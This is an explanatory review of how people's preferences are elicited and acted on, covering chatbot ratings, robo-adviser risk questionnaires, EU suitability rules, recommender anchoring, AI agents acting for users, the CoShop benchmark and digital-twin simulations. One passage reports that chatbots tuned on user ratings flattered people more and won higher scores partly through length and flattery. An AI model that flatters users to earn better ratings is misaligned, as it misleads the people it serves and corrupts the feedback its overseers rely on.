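In a survey before their first conversation, PRISM participants rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy, safety and creativity. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared these priorities with 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. The ratings varied with features the survey hadn't asked about. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a score 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings were also associated with higher scores, and refusals with lower ones.

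Whether people's ratings matched their stated priorities depended on how the researchers measured each quality. When Chen and colleagues measured qualities by features of the text, such as counting cautionary phrases to measure safety, people's priorities had no significant effect on their ratings on average. But people who prioritised a quality gave relatively higher scores to chatbots that other participants considered strong on it. Some of the apparent conflict between people's stated priorities and their ratings therefore comes from poor measures, since an answer can seem safe without containing many warnings.

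Specific requests predicted how much length affected people's ratings better than general priorities did. People who asked for shorter answers in one conversation gave length less weight when they rated answers in later ones.

Chen and colleagues also found evidence of lasting differences in how much weight people gave to length and several other features. The weights estimated from two halves of a person's conversations had an average correlation of only 0.02, but a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate that person's weights. Even simulated people with stable differences produced correlations of 0.04 at most, so the low correlation does not show that people lack stable preferences.

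For the same reason, an individual's choices were hard to predict. The most useful personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general raised it by 1.11. But *PluriHarms* reports that personalised predictions of harm ratings were significantly more accurate than predictions based on consensus, which would be surprising if most of its ratings were non-attitudes.

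PRISM participants also described in their own words how they wanted an AI to behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed all 1,500 descriptions. Truthfulness was the most common wish, at 49 percent, and no other quality reached a quarter. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, while others wanted facts that were unpopular or politically incorrect. Of those who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57 percent wanted it and 33 percent rejected it.

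Many wishes were conditional, for example that a chatbot should never sound human unless asked. A reward model takes the prompt into account, so it could learn such exceptions, but only if people rate answers both where the exception applies and where it doesn't. The descriptions averaged only 40 words and reflect what came to mind first, and two coders agreed only moderately on what they meant.

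These general wishes seem to last longer than individual ratings. When Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants the descriptions they had written in 2023, 92 percent agreed that the text still reflected their preferences. This is an easy test, because people may readily endorse their own words. When participants had the chance to make changes, 47 percent did.

People's responses to chatbots trained on the old ratings are a better test of whether those ratings contained lasting preferences. Kirk and colleagues tuned one chatbot on everyone's 2023 ratings and another on each person's own ratings as well. Participants didn't know which chatbot was which. The odds that they ranked either tuned chatbot first were 1.6 to 1.7 times the odds for the untuned version. Ratings that were pure noise could not have produced this result. However, much of the advantage came from longer answers,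 especially for the chatbot tuned only on pooled ratings. The tuned chatbots also flattered people more and behaved more like friends, and participants gave higher scores to answers with both traits.

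## Field evidence from investor questionnaires and product ratings

Investment firms have acted on customers' answers for much longer than chatbot developers have, and they do so with the customers' own money. The firms' records show what ordinary people do after they answer, which few experiments can show. But customers' behaviour also depends on the advice they got, the default option and what they could afford, so it is only indirect evidence about their preferences.

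### From questionnaire to portfolio

An automated adviser typically combines a client's answers into a score, assigns the score to a risk band, and gives everyone in that band the same mix of investments. Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019), in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, report that Wealthfront's scores run from 0.5 to 10 in steps of 0.5, which makes 20 possible scores. They also cite an industry overview of more than 200 robo-advisers, most of which used online questionnaires and chose portfolios by mean-variance analysis. This method looks for the portfolio with the highest value of

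expected return − (γ / 2) × variance of return

where γ is the client's risk aversion. If the only options are a share fund and a safe account, the best proportion to put in shares over a single period is

proportion in shares = expected extra return / (γ × variance)

In their illustrations, Capponi and colleagues assume that shares return 10 percentage points a year more than the safe account, with a standard deviation of 20 percent, or a variance of 0.04.

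Suppose the investor from the hypothetical case answers three questions, each scored from 0 to 10. She scores 6 for her willingness to take risks, 5 for the loss she could accept in a year, and 4 for how she would react to a crash. The program averages these to 5 and places her in a middle band, for which the firm has set γ at 5. It then puts 0.10 / (5 × 0.04) = 50 percent of her portfolio in shares. If she had scored 7 on the crash question, her average would be 6, which would move her to the next band, where γ is 4, and raise her share allocation to 62.5 percent.

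But her answers don't determine γ. A firm that set γ at 3 for the middle band would put 83 percent of her money in shares given the same answers. Capponi and colleagues leave this step out of their model by assuming that the client reports γ directly. Even from a perfectly stable score, the firm learns only that she wants more risk than some clients and less than others, and it still has to decide how much risk that is.

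### What the rules require

In the European Union, a firm must assess what is suitable for a client before giving investment advice or managing a portfolio. The *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, explain how to do this, including for robo-advisers. Several of the guidelines deal with the kinds of influence that experiments have found. Firms should consider the order of their questions and avoid layouts that steer people towards an answer or questions that ask about several things at once.

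In its guidelines, ESMA also tells firms not to rely on clients' own assessments of their risk tolerance. Firms should ask how large a loss a client would accept over a given period, rather than whether the client is comfortable with risk. They can also use charts or concrete figures to ask how clients would react if their portfolio fell in value. By this standard, asking people to rate their risk tolerance from 0 to 10 is a poor method, although such ratings have predicted behaviour better than paid lottery tasks in several large surveys. Those surveys mostly didn't include the kind of loss question ESMA recommends, so they aren't enough to judge whether its advice is good.

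Firms must also take reasonable steps to check that answers are reliable and consistent. For example, a questionnaire could alert clients to contradictory answers and suggest that they reconsider. Such a check should catch misread questions, but the business students whose prices were arbitrary yet consistent would have passed it.

ESMA expects firms to review client information regularly, but lets them decide how often. Riskier profiles may need more frequent updates, and an event such as retirement may trigger one. Firms should also watch for profiles that change too often or just before a recommended investment, because a salesperson might have persuaded the client to change their answers to make an unsuitable product appear suitable.

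American rules are less specific about questionnaires. Robo-advisers are fiduciaries under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, so they must act in the client's best interest. The SEC's 2019 interpretation of that duty calls for advisers to make a reasonable inquiry into the client's objectives and update it when circumstances change, but it doesn't set a fixed interval for updates.

The European rules on suitability tests nearly changed in 2026. In its *Request to ESMA for technical advice* (2026), the European Commission expected a reform of the tests to become law by January 2027. Firms would no longer have had to assess clients' knowledge and experience when recommending simple, diversified and cheap products, according to A&O Shearman's *Council of EU and EP reach provisional agreement*. But the European Parliament rejected the directive by 15 votes on 12 November, according to Renew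 Europe's *Making investors out of Europeans* (2026).

### Whether scores explain portfolios

If advisers follow their clients' answers, clients who say they tolerate more risk should hold riskier portfolios. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014), in *Retail Financial Advice*, tested this with records from four Canadian financial institutions, covering more than 10,000 human advisers and about 800,000 clients. On average, the least risk-tolerant clients held 40 percent of their portfolios in risky assets and the most risk-tolerant held 80 percent.

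Clients varied widely around these averages. Risk tolerance, age, income, investment horizon and the other recorded characteristics together explained only 13 percent of the differences in the share of their portfolios that clients held in risky assets. When Foerster and colleagues added the identity of the adviser, the figure rose to 32 percent. An adviser at the 75th percentile put 20 percentage points more of a client's portfolio into risky assets than one at the 25th.

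Clients may choose advisers who share their tastes, so the adviser's identity could reflect differences between clients that the forms missed. To check this, Foerster and colleagues studied clients who had changed advisers and controlled for every lasting difference between them, recorded or not. These differences explained 30 percent of the variation in portfolio risk, and adding the adviser's identity raised this to 45 percent. Over half of the advisers also invested at their own firm, and the risk in an adviser's own portfolio was by far the strongest predictor of the risk in their clients' portfolios.

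The 13 percent figure shows that advisers weren't following the forms closely. If every adviser had simply followed the form, it would explain nearly all of the differences between portfolios. That would be true even if clients had ticked boxes at random, so the low figure doesn't show whether their answers were any good.

A robo-adviser sets the portfolio according to the client's questionnaire score, so the two will match almost perfectly even if the answers are arbitrary. To test its questionnaire, a firm therefore needs to look at behaviour it doesn't control, such as what clients do with their other savings.

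The Dutch survey by Bokern and colleagues comes closer to such a test, because official records show all of a household's savings and investments. After correction for noise, people who rated their willingness to take financial risks one standard deviation higher were 11 percentage points more likely to have investments, an increase of 37 percent. Those who rated their willingness to take risks in general one standard deviation higher had about 20 percent less in savings.

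The researchers controlled for income and other wealth, so these differences probably don't come only from what people could afford. But the records date from January 2020 and the survey from May and June, so the answers matched what people had already done. Some people may have rated themselves as willing to take risks because they owned shares. The records also don't show who had followed an adviser's recommendation.

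The paid lottery tasks may have done worse partly because some people didn't fully understand them. Among the 1,114 participants who made no detectable mistakes and gave the instructions the highest rating for clarity, three of the four tasks were related to owning investments. On one list of lotteries, taking one standard deviation more risk was associated with a 10-percentage-point higher chance of having investments, compared with 2 points in the full sample. The tasks still predicted savings and debt poorly.

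### Scores after a market fall

A market crash tests how stable risk scores are, and investors' answers in 2008 and 2009 gave conflicting results. In *Time Varying Risk Aversion*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2018) used a repeated survey of an Italian bank's clients and found them substantially more risk-averse after the crisis, on both a descriptive question and a question about a gamble. Fear may partly explain this, because students who watched a horror film also became more cautious about a gamble.

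Weber, Weber and Nosić (2013) reached a different conclusion in *Who Takes Risks When and Why* after repeatedly surveying customers of a British online broker during the financial crisis. Customers' willingness to invest in a hypothetical choice changed considerably, but their general attitudes to risk were fairly stable. The changes in willingness to invest were associated with changes in how risky and how profitable customers expected the market to be.

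The two surveys used different questions and different people, so both results may be right. Answers to a question about how much someone would invest depend on expectations as well as tastes, while a general self-description depends less on expectations. A firm that follows ESMA's advice to ask how clients would react to a fall may therefore get scores that move more with the market.

Scores can also shift without a crash. Between the two waves of Bokern and colleagues' survey in May and June 2020, the average rating for financial risk rose from 4.3 to 4.6, and the general and health ratings rose by about as much. People's outlook may have been changing during the first pandemic lockdown, and other questions in the survey could also have influenced the second set of answers.

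### How often to ask again

If scores change partly because of life events and partly because of recent market news, asking more often has a cost as well as a benefit. Capponi and colleagues built a model of this trade-off. In their model, a client has a true level of risk aversion, which depends on her age, her personal circumstances and the state of the economy. Whenever the program asks, recent returns distort her answer:

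reported risk aversion = true risk aversion × e^(−β × average surprise)

The average surprise is the market's average monthly return since the last questionnaire minus the expected monthly return, and β is how strongly the investor reacts to it. Suppose β is 4 and the market does 5 percentage points worse than expected in one month. If she answers the questionnaire every month, her next answer will overstate her risk aversion by 22 percent, because e^0.2 is 1.22. If she answers every three months and the market did as expected in the other two, the surprise averages 1.7 points and the overstatement is 7 percent.

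Waiting longer dilutes the effect of market news, but it also means that the program may miss a change in her circumstances. Capponi and colleagues derive an approximation for the resulting error in her risk tolerance, which is 1/γ. With slightly different notation, it is

average error ≈ 0.8 × ((1 − q) × b + q × √(b² + s²))

Here b is the typical distortion from market news, which shrinks with the square root of the number of months between questionnaires. The average chance that the investor's circumstances have changed since she last answered is q, and the typical size of such a change is s. The factor of 0.8 converts a standard deviation into an average error.

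The table applies this formula with the paper's illustrative values: a β of 4, a 5 percent monthly chance of a personal change, and an s of 0.64, which is enough to nearly double or halve her risk aversion.

| Months between questionnaires | Distortion from market news (b) | Chance of a missed change (q) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 5% | 13% |
| 4 | 0.12 | 7.5% | 12% |
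| 6 | 0.09 | 12.5% | 13% |
| 12 | 0.07 | 27.5% | 18% |

With these values, the best interval is about four months, and asking monthly is about as bad as asking yearly. For a client who should have half her money in shares, a 12 percent error is about six percentage points. The best interval gets longer if she reacts more strongly to the market or if the market is more volatile, and shorter if her circumstances change more often or by larger amounts. The program should ask constantly if she never reacted to market news, and only once if her circumstances never changed.

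Capponi and colleagues note that firms already discourage clients from changing their risk scores often. Wealthfront limited clients to one change a month and encouraged anyone who attempted more than three in a year to find another investment manager.

In the model, waiting longer helps only if the client reacts to average returns over the whole interval. If she reacted only to last month's headlines, her answer would be equally distorted however long the program had waited, and a longer interval would leave the program acting on that answer for longer. The program also uses her latest answer without correcting for market returns. It can see those returns, so it could make the correction if it knew her β, and then it could ask every month without harm. Capponi and colleagues suggest ways of estimating β from the past trades of similar investors, but a correction based on other people might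 not suit her.

The model also leaves out ordinary random error, which would be a reason to ask more often and average the answers.

The model's biggest assumption is that the client has a true risk aversion apart from her answers. In the model, greater caution in a recession counts as a real change in preference, but greater caution after a bad month counts as a bias. The justification is that, once the state of the economy is known, past returns in the model don't help predict future ones. This is a reason to think the client is mistaken about the market, but it doesn't show that she has a different underlying preference. Someone who thinks people construct their preferences could use the same equations, but would call the "true" value a decision about which influences to ignore.

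### Pension funds and the average member

Dutch pension funds use preference surveys to make decisions for groups. Under the Future of Pensions Act, which took effect in July 2023, a fund must research its members' risk preferences at least once every five years. It combines the results with members' characteristics and scientific findings to decide how much investment risk each age group should bear.

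Random errors mostly cancel out across a group this large. If single answers on the 0-to-10 scale have a random error of about 1.5 points, the average of 1,600 answers has an error of about 0.04 points (1.5 / √1,600).

The effect of the format doesn't cancel out, and it would greatly change how much the construction workers' fund invests in shares. With the mean-variance formula and market assumptions used above, the median risk aversion of 5.6 from one task implies 45 percent in shares, and the 3.1 from another implies 81 percent. The 0.2 from the third implies borrowing to invest more than 12 times the members' savings. A real fund would use a more elaborate calculation and reject the third result, but it would still have to choose between the first two.

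Switching to self-ratings wouldn't solve this. They track people's finances better than lottery tasks do but, as Bokern and colleagues acknowledge, they don't provide the quantitative estimates an investment formula needs. One compromise would be to use self-ratings to decide which age groups should take more risk, and to set the overall level of risk another way.

However, Bokern and colleagues didn't survey the members of a particular fund, and participants could win at most 186 euros in a task. People may decide quite differently about their retirement income.

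### Rating the same film twice

Recommender systems, which suggest films or products based on past ratings, raise the same questions with much lower stakes. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, had people rate the same films in three separate sessions. The typical (root-mean-square) difference between two ratings of the same film by the same person ranged from 0.56 to 0.82 stars, depending on the comparison. Strong opinions were more consistent than mild ones.

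If both ratings contain independent errors of the same size, the error in a single rating is the difference divided by √2, or about 0.4 to 0.6 stars. Even a program with a perfect model of everyone's taste would miss their next rating by that much.

In the same year, the winners of the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings, achieved an error of about 0.86 stars. Comparing the squared errors suggests that inconsistent ratings could account for between a fifth and just under half of the winners' squared error (0.16 / 0.73 to 0.33 / 0.73). This estimate is rough because the people and films were different, but it suggests that much of the error came from the programs rather than the raters.

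In *Rate it Again*, also from 2009, Amatriain and colleagues used repeated ratings to clean the data, which made the recommendations significantly more accurate. If the ratings had been non-attitudes, with no underlying preference to recover, cleaning them wouldn't have helped. But people may still have reconstructed their preferences in a similar way each time.

### Predictions that pull ratings

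Many sites show a predicted rating next to the box where people enter their own. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked users of the film site MovieLens to re-rate films. For some films, the researchers had set the displayed prediction too high or too low. People's new ratings moved towards the displayed number, whether or not it was accurate. But they didn't follow it blindly, and they could tell that something was wrong with a system that gave manipulated predictions.

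This is the anchoring effect from the laboratory, but in a recommender system it also affects the data the system learns from. Suppose a man would give a film 3 stars without seeing a prediction, but the site shows him a prediction of 4 and he enters 3.3. The site records an error of 0.7 stars when the real error was 1, so its predictions look better than they are. It then trains on the inflated rating and slightly overestimates how much he likes such films.

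In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues had participants rate a television programme immediately after watching it, so that they would not have forgotten what they thought of it, as people may with an old film. Those who had seen a higher predicted rating still rated the programme higher. The effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was, which suggests that they treated the prediction partly as information. In a further experiment, ratings rose or fell roughly in proportion to the change in the prediction.

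The researchers describe the ratings as constructed preferences. A more modest explanation is that viewers knew how much they had enjoyed the programme but not which number to give it, and used the prediction as a guide to the scale. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), a later series of experiments by the same group, found that higher displayed ratings also raised the prices people were willing to pay for songs. This makes it less likely that displayed ratings affect only how people use the rating scale. But people may also find it hard to put a number on what they would pay, as the experiments with business students showed.

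Ordinary site data can't measure this effect reliably, because a prediction can be close to the user's rating either because it was accurate or because it influenced the rating. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) avoided this problem in *Social Influence Bias* by running an experiment on a live news site. They gave randomly chosen comments one positive vote as soon as they were posted. The next reader was 32 percent more likely to upvote these comments than untreated ones, and the treated comments' final scores were 25 percent higher on average. A negative first vote had no such lasting effect, because other readers corrected it.

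Those readers were responding to other people's votes rather than to a prediction of their own taste, so the size of the effect may not carry over to recommender systems. But the method would work for investment questionnaires. A firm could randomly vary the order or wording of its questions, check whether the scores differ, and see which version better predicts what clients do with money that the firm doesn't manage. Randomisation would make the clients who answered each version alike, on average, in the advice they had received and in what they could afford.

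## Proposals and tests for AI agents that act for a user

A robo-adviser makes one kind of decision, so its designers know roughly what to ask, but a general AI agent might both book someone's flight and buy shares for them. In a 2024 report partly funded by OpenAI, Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss how much risk such an agent should take for a particular person, and whether any way of asking people about risk is good enough to decide this.

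### Copying the user or offering a menu

People who want the same things and agree about the odds can still want different decisions. In the report's example, Nate and Kate both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. The fashionable restaurant doesn't take reservations, and both think they have a 50 percent chance of getting a table. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books the mediocre restaurant. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds couldn't make the right choice for both of them.

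Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to build an AI agent that acts for a user. A proxy agent represents the user and takes the risks the user would take. An off-the-shelf agent is a tool that the user picks from a menu, and the developer sets its attitude to risk in advance.

The menu resembles the choice of funds in a retirement plan. The report reproduces an example from the broker Charles Schwab that shows how three portfolios would have performed from 1970 to 2014. The conservative one, with 30 percent in stocks, would have turned $10,000 into about $390,000, with a worst loss of 14 percent. The aggressive one, with 80 percent in stocks, would have reached about $892,000, with a worst loss of 44 percent. Customers can compare these results without rating their own attitude to risk. But choosing from a menu is still a way of eliciting preferences, and the choice could depend on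 which portfolios the firm shows together.

Which model is better depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser gambles a cautious woman's pension and wins. If she was cautious only to make sure she had enough money, she has lost nothing. If she also objects to the risk itself, the adviser has acted against her wishes, even though she is richer. The first view favours off-the-shelf agents and the second favours proxies.

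Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards the menu. A proxy needs accurate information about one person's attitude to risk, which is hard to get. Developers may be liable for reckless agents, and agents shouldn't copy every user. For example, a self-driving car shouldn't imitate an owner who drives 30 miles an hour over the speed limit.

### The case against lottery questions

Developers could fit an agent to what users do, to what they say about themselves, or to their choices between options. The last of these is how RLHF works, and lists of lotteries would supply suitable data. The report adapts the idea to travel, with a choice between two journeys:

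- Long layover: a 40 percent chance of taking 14 hours and a 60 percent chance of taking 16
- Short layover: a 40 percent chance of taking 8 hours and a 60 percent chance of taking 20

Both options average 15.2 hours, so someone who picks the long layover is presumably avoiding the risk of a very long journey. An agent could gradually improve the riskier option to find when the user switches to it, as Holt and Laury did with money.

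Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against fitting agents to hypothetical choices of this kind, because such choices predict real ones poorly and the answers vary with the task, the stakes and the wording. An agent that calculates a precise number from a few such answers will partly fit their noise, and may make bookings that the user dislikes.

They doubt that a better formula would solve the problem. Economists have several competing theories of how people handle risk. Different people seem to fit different theories, and the same person may fit different ones at different times. Someone who buys both insurance and lottery tickets, for instance, avoids risk in one case and seeks it in the other.

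These objections are more convincing for questions about gambles over money than for the question about the two journeys. The travel question closely resembles a decision the agent will have to make, and Clatterbuck and colleagues themselves recommend questions that resemble real choices. Someone's answer might be a reasonable guide for choosing their layovers but a poor one for making decisions about their pension.

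### Five classes from one question

Their alternative starts with the 0-to-10 question about willingness to take risks, which has proved more reliable than lottery tasks in household surveys. The answer puts the user in one of five classes, each with preset behaviour. The report's example is how early people arrive for an international flight.

| Class | Answer | Arrives before the flight |
|---|---|---|
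| Extreme risk aversion | 0–1 | 6 hours |
| Additional risk aversion | 2–3 | 4 hours |
| Default | 4–6 | 3 hours |
| Additional risk love | 7–8 | 2 hours |
| Extreme risk love | 9–10 | 1 hour |

The hours are only an example. Designers could ask experts to set them, or calculate them from data on delays. For instance, the most cautious agent might plan for the worst 5 percent of days.

After this rough start, the agent learns the user's preferences separately in each area of life. After a few bookings, it might ask whether the layovers were too long, too short or just right. If a cautious user keeps choosing tight connections, the agent suggests tighter ones but doesn't infer that she wants riskier investments. It can also move her to another class if her behaviour differs greatly from her self-rating.

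Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend methods specific to each area, so it is odd to begin with the general question. An agent that only books travel could just ask about travel.

Learning from behaviour has a problem too, because the agent's suggestions affect what the user does. If it suggests leaving three hours before a flight and she does, her departure time doesn't show when she would have left on her own. Predictions on the film site MovieLens similarly influenced the ratings it collected. Asking the user for feedback helps, since she can say that the wait was too long.

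Clatterbuck and colleagues haven't tested the proposal. They predict that sorting people into preset classes may work better than learning alone, and they call for more research.

### The same user a week later

To see how much the first step can achieve, suppose users' answers average 5, with a standard deviation of 2.4 and a reliability of 0.61. A traveller answers 6, so the agent puts her in the default class and plans for her to arrive three hours early. Nothing in her life has changed when she answers the question again a week later.

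If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, the best prediction for her second answer is 5 + 0.61 × (6 − 5) = 5.61. The standard deviation around this prediction is 2.4 × √(1 − 0.61²), or about 1.9 points, because both of her answers contain random error. Real answers are whole numbers, so the approximation treats the default class as everything from 3.5 to 6.5. The chance that she lands in it again is

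Φ((6.5 − 5.61) / 1.9) − Φ((3.5 − 5.61) / 1.9) ≈ 0.68 − 0.13 = 0.55

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its mean. She therefore has about a 55 percent chance of staying in the same class. She has a 32 percent chance of landing in one of the two more adventurous classes, and a 13 percent chance of landing in one of the two more cautious ones.

Even the 55 percent is less informative than it looks, because about 47 percent of all users would be in the default class. The table repeats the calculation for higher first answers.

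| First answer | Class | Same class next time | Default class next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Default | 55% | 55% |
| 7 | Additional risk love | 33% | 48% |
| 8 | Additional risk love | 38% | 39% |
| 9 | Extreme risk love | 29% | 29% |
| 10 | Extreme risk love | 41% | 20% |

Someone who answers 7 is more likely to fall in the default class next time than in the same class again. An agent could allow for this by classifying people by the best estimate of their usual answer instead of the answer they gave. It would then put her in the default class from the start, because her estimate is 5 + 0.61 × (7 − 5), or about 6.2. But even an answer of 10 gives an estimate of only 8.05, so no single answer would put anyone in an extreme class.

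That seems a sensible precaution before an agent lets someone arrive one hour before an international flight. But the bell curve fits poorly at the ends of the scale. It predicts that about 3 percent of people will answer 0, but about 7 percent of the German respondents did. Some extreme answers may therefore be firmer than the calculation suggests.

Coarse classes still help. The traveller has only about a 20 percent chance of ticking exactly 6 again, so an agent with a separate setting for each number would usually change its behaviour for no good reason. With five classes, it would do so less than half the time. Her answer also has a 92 percent chance of falling in the default class or one next to it, which means arriving between two and four hours early. Later feedback can correct an error of that size.

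However, the classes don't make her answer more accurate. A 4 and a 6 fall in the same class, but the smaller difference between a 6 and a 7 changes her time at the airport by an hour.

### Helping users form a preference

Most people can at least give a number when asked about risk, but shoppers may have no view about things that will matter to them later. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that agents should help people form preferences as well as ask about them.

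Someone buying her first hiking boots can state her size and budget. But if she has never heard of lug depth, which affects the terrain a boot can handle, she can't say what depth she wants. Asking her more questions won't help until she knows why lug depth matters.

Saracay and colleagues borrow a distinction from economics between three kinds of product feature:

- Search features, such as price, are ones on which people already have a preference, so a question is enough.
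- Experience features are ones on which people know what they like only when they see examples.
- Credence features, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell, require an explanation first.

To test this, they asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. All 25 asked for help with at least one feature, so none could state every preference without help. Participants then stated a preference in 85 percent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 percent after an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature drew the same type of response from everyone, so an agent can't use one fixed list of what to explain.

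The study counted any written answer as a preference, so a participant who typed something vague to finish the task would have counted the same as one who had recognised exactly what she wanted. The percentages also don't measure whether people would have stated the same preferences after seeing different examples. If they wouldn't, an agent that offers help also steers them to some extent.

### A shopping test with a fixed answer

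Saracay and colleagues also built CoShop, a benchmark in which AI agents help simulated shoppers choose clothes, films or books. Each domain has 100 shoppers, each corresponding to a real customer in an existing dataset. The shopper's target is the last item the customer bought or rated highly.

The simulated shopper starts out aware of only a few of its preferences, on average about 4 of 37 for clothes. The agent has up to five turns to ask questions, show items and explain features. Each of these actions adds a feature to the shopper's known preferences if it is the right kind of help for that feature. The agent then searches the catalogue and recommends five items, and the shopper picks one using only the preferences it knows about. The agent succeeds if the shopper picks the target.

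The highest score among the five language models was 56 percent, by GPT-5.2 on clothes. The best scores were 46 percent on films and 20 percent on books. The models mainly had trouble learning the shopper's preferences, rather than searching for products. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94 percent when it received all the preferences at the start, but 28 percent when it had to learn them through conversation. GPT-5.2 averaged 57 percent when questions alone could reveal every preference, and 28 percent when some preferences required examples or explanations.

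The models asked many questions but didn't explain technical features unprompted, so the shoppers never formed preferences about them. The models also described items incompletely. GPT-4.1 mini's average score rose from 36 to 46 percent when full descriptions replaced its own. Much of the shortfall therefore looks fixable, and newer models may already do better.

Despite the paper's emphasis on construction, CoShop mainly tests discovery. The target is fixed before the conversation starts, so the agent can reveal what the shopper wants but can't change it. The shoppers also never forget a preference or change their minds, which Saracay and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. This setup is close to Plott's view that people discover preferences they already had.

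If people construct their preferences, a shopper who sees heavy boots first may end up wanting a different pair than if she had seen light ones first. CoShop couldn't score that conversation, because no correct pair would exist before it began. To test this, researchers could randomly vary which examples real shoppers see first and check whether their final choices differ.

CoShop's method of assigning features to the three categories is also questionable. It infers the category from how often customers chose a feature compared with how common that feature is in the catalogue. This makes the author's name a credence feature for all 100 book buyers, meaning that they need a technical explanation before they can state a preference about it. Readers can usually name an author they like without one, so some of the difficulty of the book test is probably artificial.

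### Stand-ins built from interviews and surveys

An agent could predict the user's answer to a new question from what they have already said, instead of asking them. Researchers build simulated respondents, often called digital twins, by giving a language model a person's earlier answers and telling it to respond as that person would.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built AI simulations of 1,052 American adults. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer about their life and opinions for roughly two hours, then completed surveys, economic games and experiments. Two weeks later, they answered the same questions again. The table shows how well different methods predicted participants' first answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers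 withheld from each method the answers it had to predict. The last column divides each result by the rate at which participants gave the same answers two weeks later.

| Prediction based on | Correct | Relative to self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% |
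| Interview and survey, with training on other people's answers | 75.2% | 95% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Researchers often quote only the relative score. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that an earlier figure of 85 percent for Park and colleagues' interview-based stand-ins is a relative score and does not mean that 85 percent of the answers matched. Allowing for people's inconsistency is reasonable, but the relative score makes weak methods look good. Giving everyone the most common answer scores 75 percent without using any information about the individual. The interview and survey together close about two thirds of the gap between that method's score and people's agreement with themselves.

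A stand-in, like a reward model, could also exceed a person's self-agreement by always giving the person's usual answer. A stand-in with a relative score of 100 percent could therefore still have more to learn about the person's stable preferences.

The stand-ins did much worse at predicting what people did with money. Participants played five games about sharing, trust and cooperation for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from stand-ins with both the interview and the survey were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the group average for everyone was off by 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they repeated the games. These games mostly measure generosity and trust, so they don't show how well stand-ins would predict attitudes to risk. But the results are a reason not to let a stand-in split a bill or negotiate for someone just because it predicts their opinions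 well.

Later research has produced similar accuracy. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes Twin-2K-500, a dataset of 2,058 Americans that includes ten tests of economic preferences and 21 kinds of behavioural experiment. Stand-ins built from it were right 71.7 percent of the time, or about 88 percent of the rate at which people matched their own answers. But they reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026). Personal information doesn't always improve predictions. *Synthetic Personalities* also mentions the Psych-201 benchmark, on which giving an ordinary chat model a persona didn't make it better at predicting individuals.

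Stand-ins also tend to differ from one another less than real people do. One part of *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) measured how much people rely on numbers or intuition. The stand-ins' scores were close to people's on average but varied less. Park and colleagues found that the spread of stand-ins' answers was 70 percent of the real spread when they were given only demographic details, and 87 percent when they were given the interview and survey. An agent with the same tendency would treat an unusually cautious user as less cautious than she is.

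Even a perfect stand-in would copy the person's inconsistencies. If she chooses the safer of two bets but puts a higher price on the long shot, her stand-in would do the same. The developer would still have to decide whether to ask it for a choice or a price, and so which preference to act on.

### Guessing a risk attitude from a description

An agent may know only a few facts about a new user, such as her age and job. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested whether two small language models could infer people's attitudes to risk from short descriptions. Another language model wrote the 400 descriptions, half of men and half of women, so the researchers had no real people's answers to compare with the guesses.

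One of the models, Llama 3, classified 24.5 percent of the men and 94.5 percent of the women as risk-averse. For the other, OLMo 2, the figures were 16 and 90 percent. Liu and colleagues consider this consistent with earlier research, which found that women tend to be more risk-averse than men. But even if the direction of the difference is right, its size could be badly wrong.

About 78 percent of participants in the German lottery experiment were risk-averse. If half of them were men, at least 56 percent of the men must have been risk-averse, even if every woman was. That is more than twice the share that either model gave for men. The comparison isn't exact, because the models were judging people's attitudes as investors, but it suggests that the models were mostly applying a stereotype.

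The differences were much smaller when the models divided $10 between a stock fund and government bonds for each person. Llama 3 put $6.33 into stocks for the average man and $5.11 for the average woman. The differences disappeared when the models chose between gambles and sure sums. Liu and colleagues then estimated how the models valued gains and losses, and found no significant differences by sex or age. The models' guesses about people's risk preferences therefore depended on the task, much as people's own answers do.

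Liu and colleagues propose training the models to be more consistent, and report that this significantly improved the models' results on complex tasks. But the training labels come from the first task, in which the models classified each description, so the method could make a model apply its first guess more consistently without making that guess more accurate. Park and colleagues' results suggest that richer information would help more. Their stand-ins given only demographic details agreed more often with a generic simulation, which had no information about the person, than with the person.

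### What a consumer agent learns about its user

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called dots, in September 2026. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that they became available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers on December 2. Plus subscribers in the United States also got access to Wallet, which completes purchases inside ChatGPT once the user approves them.

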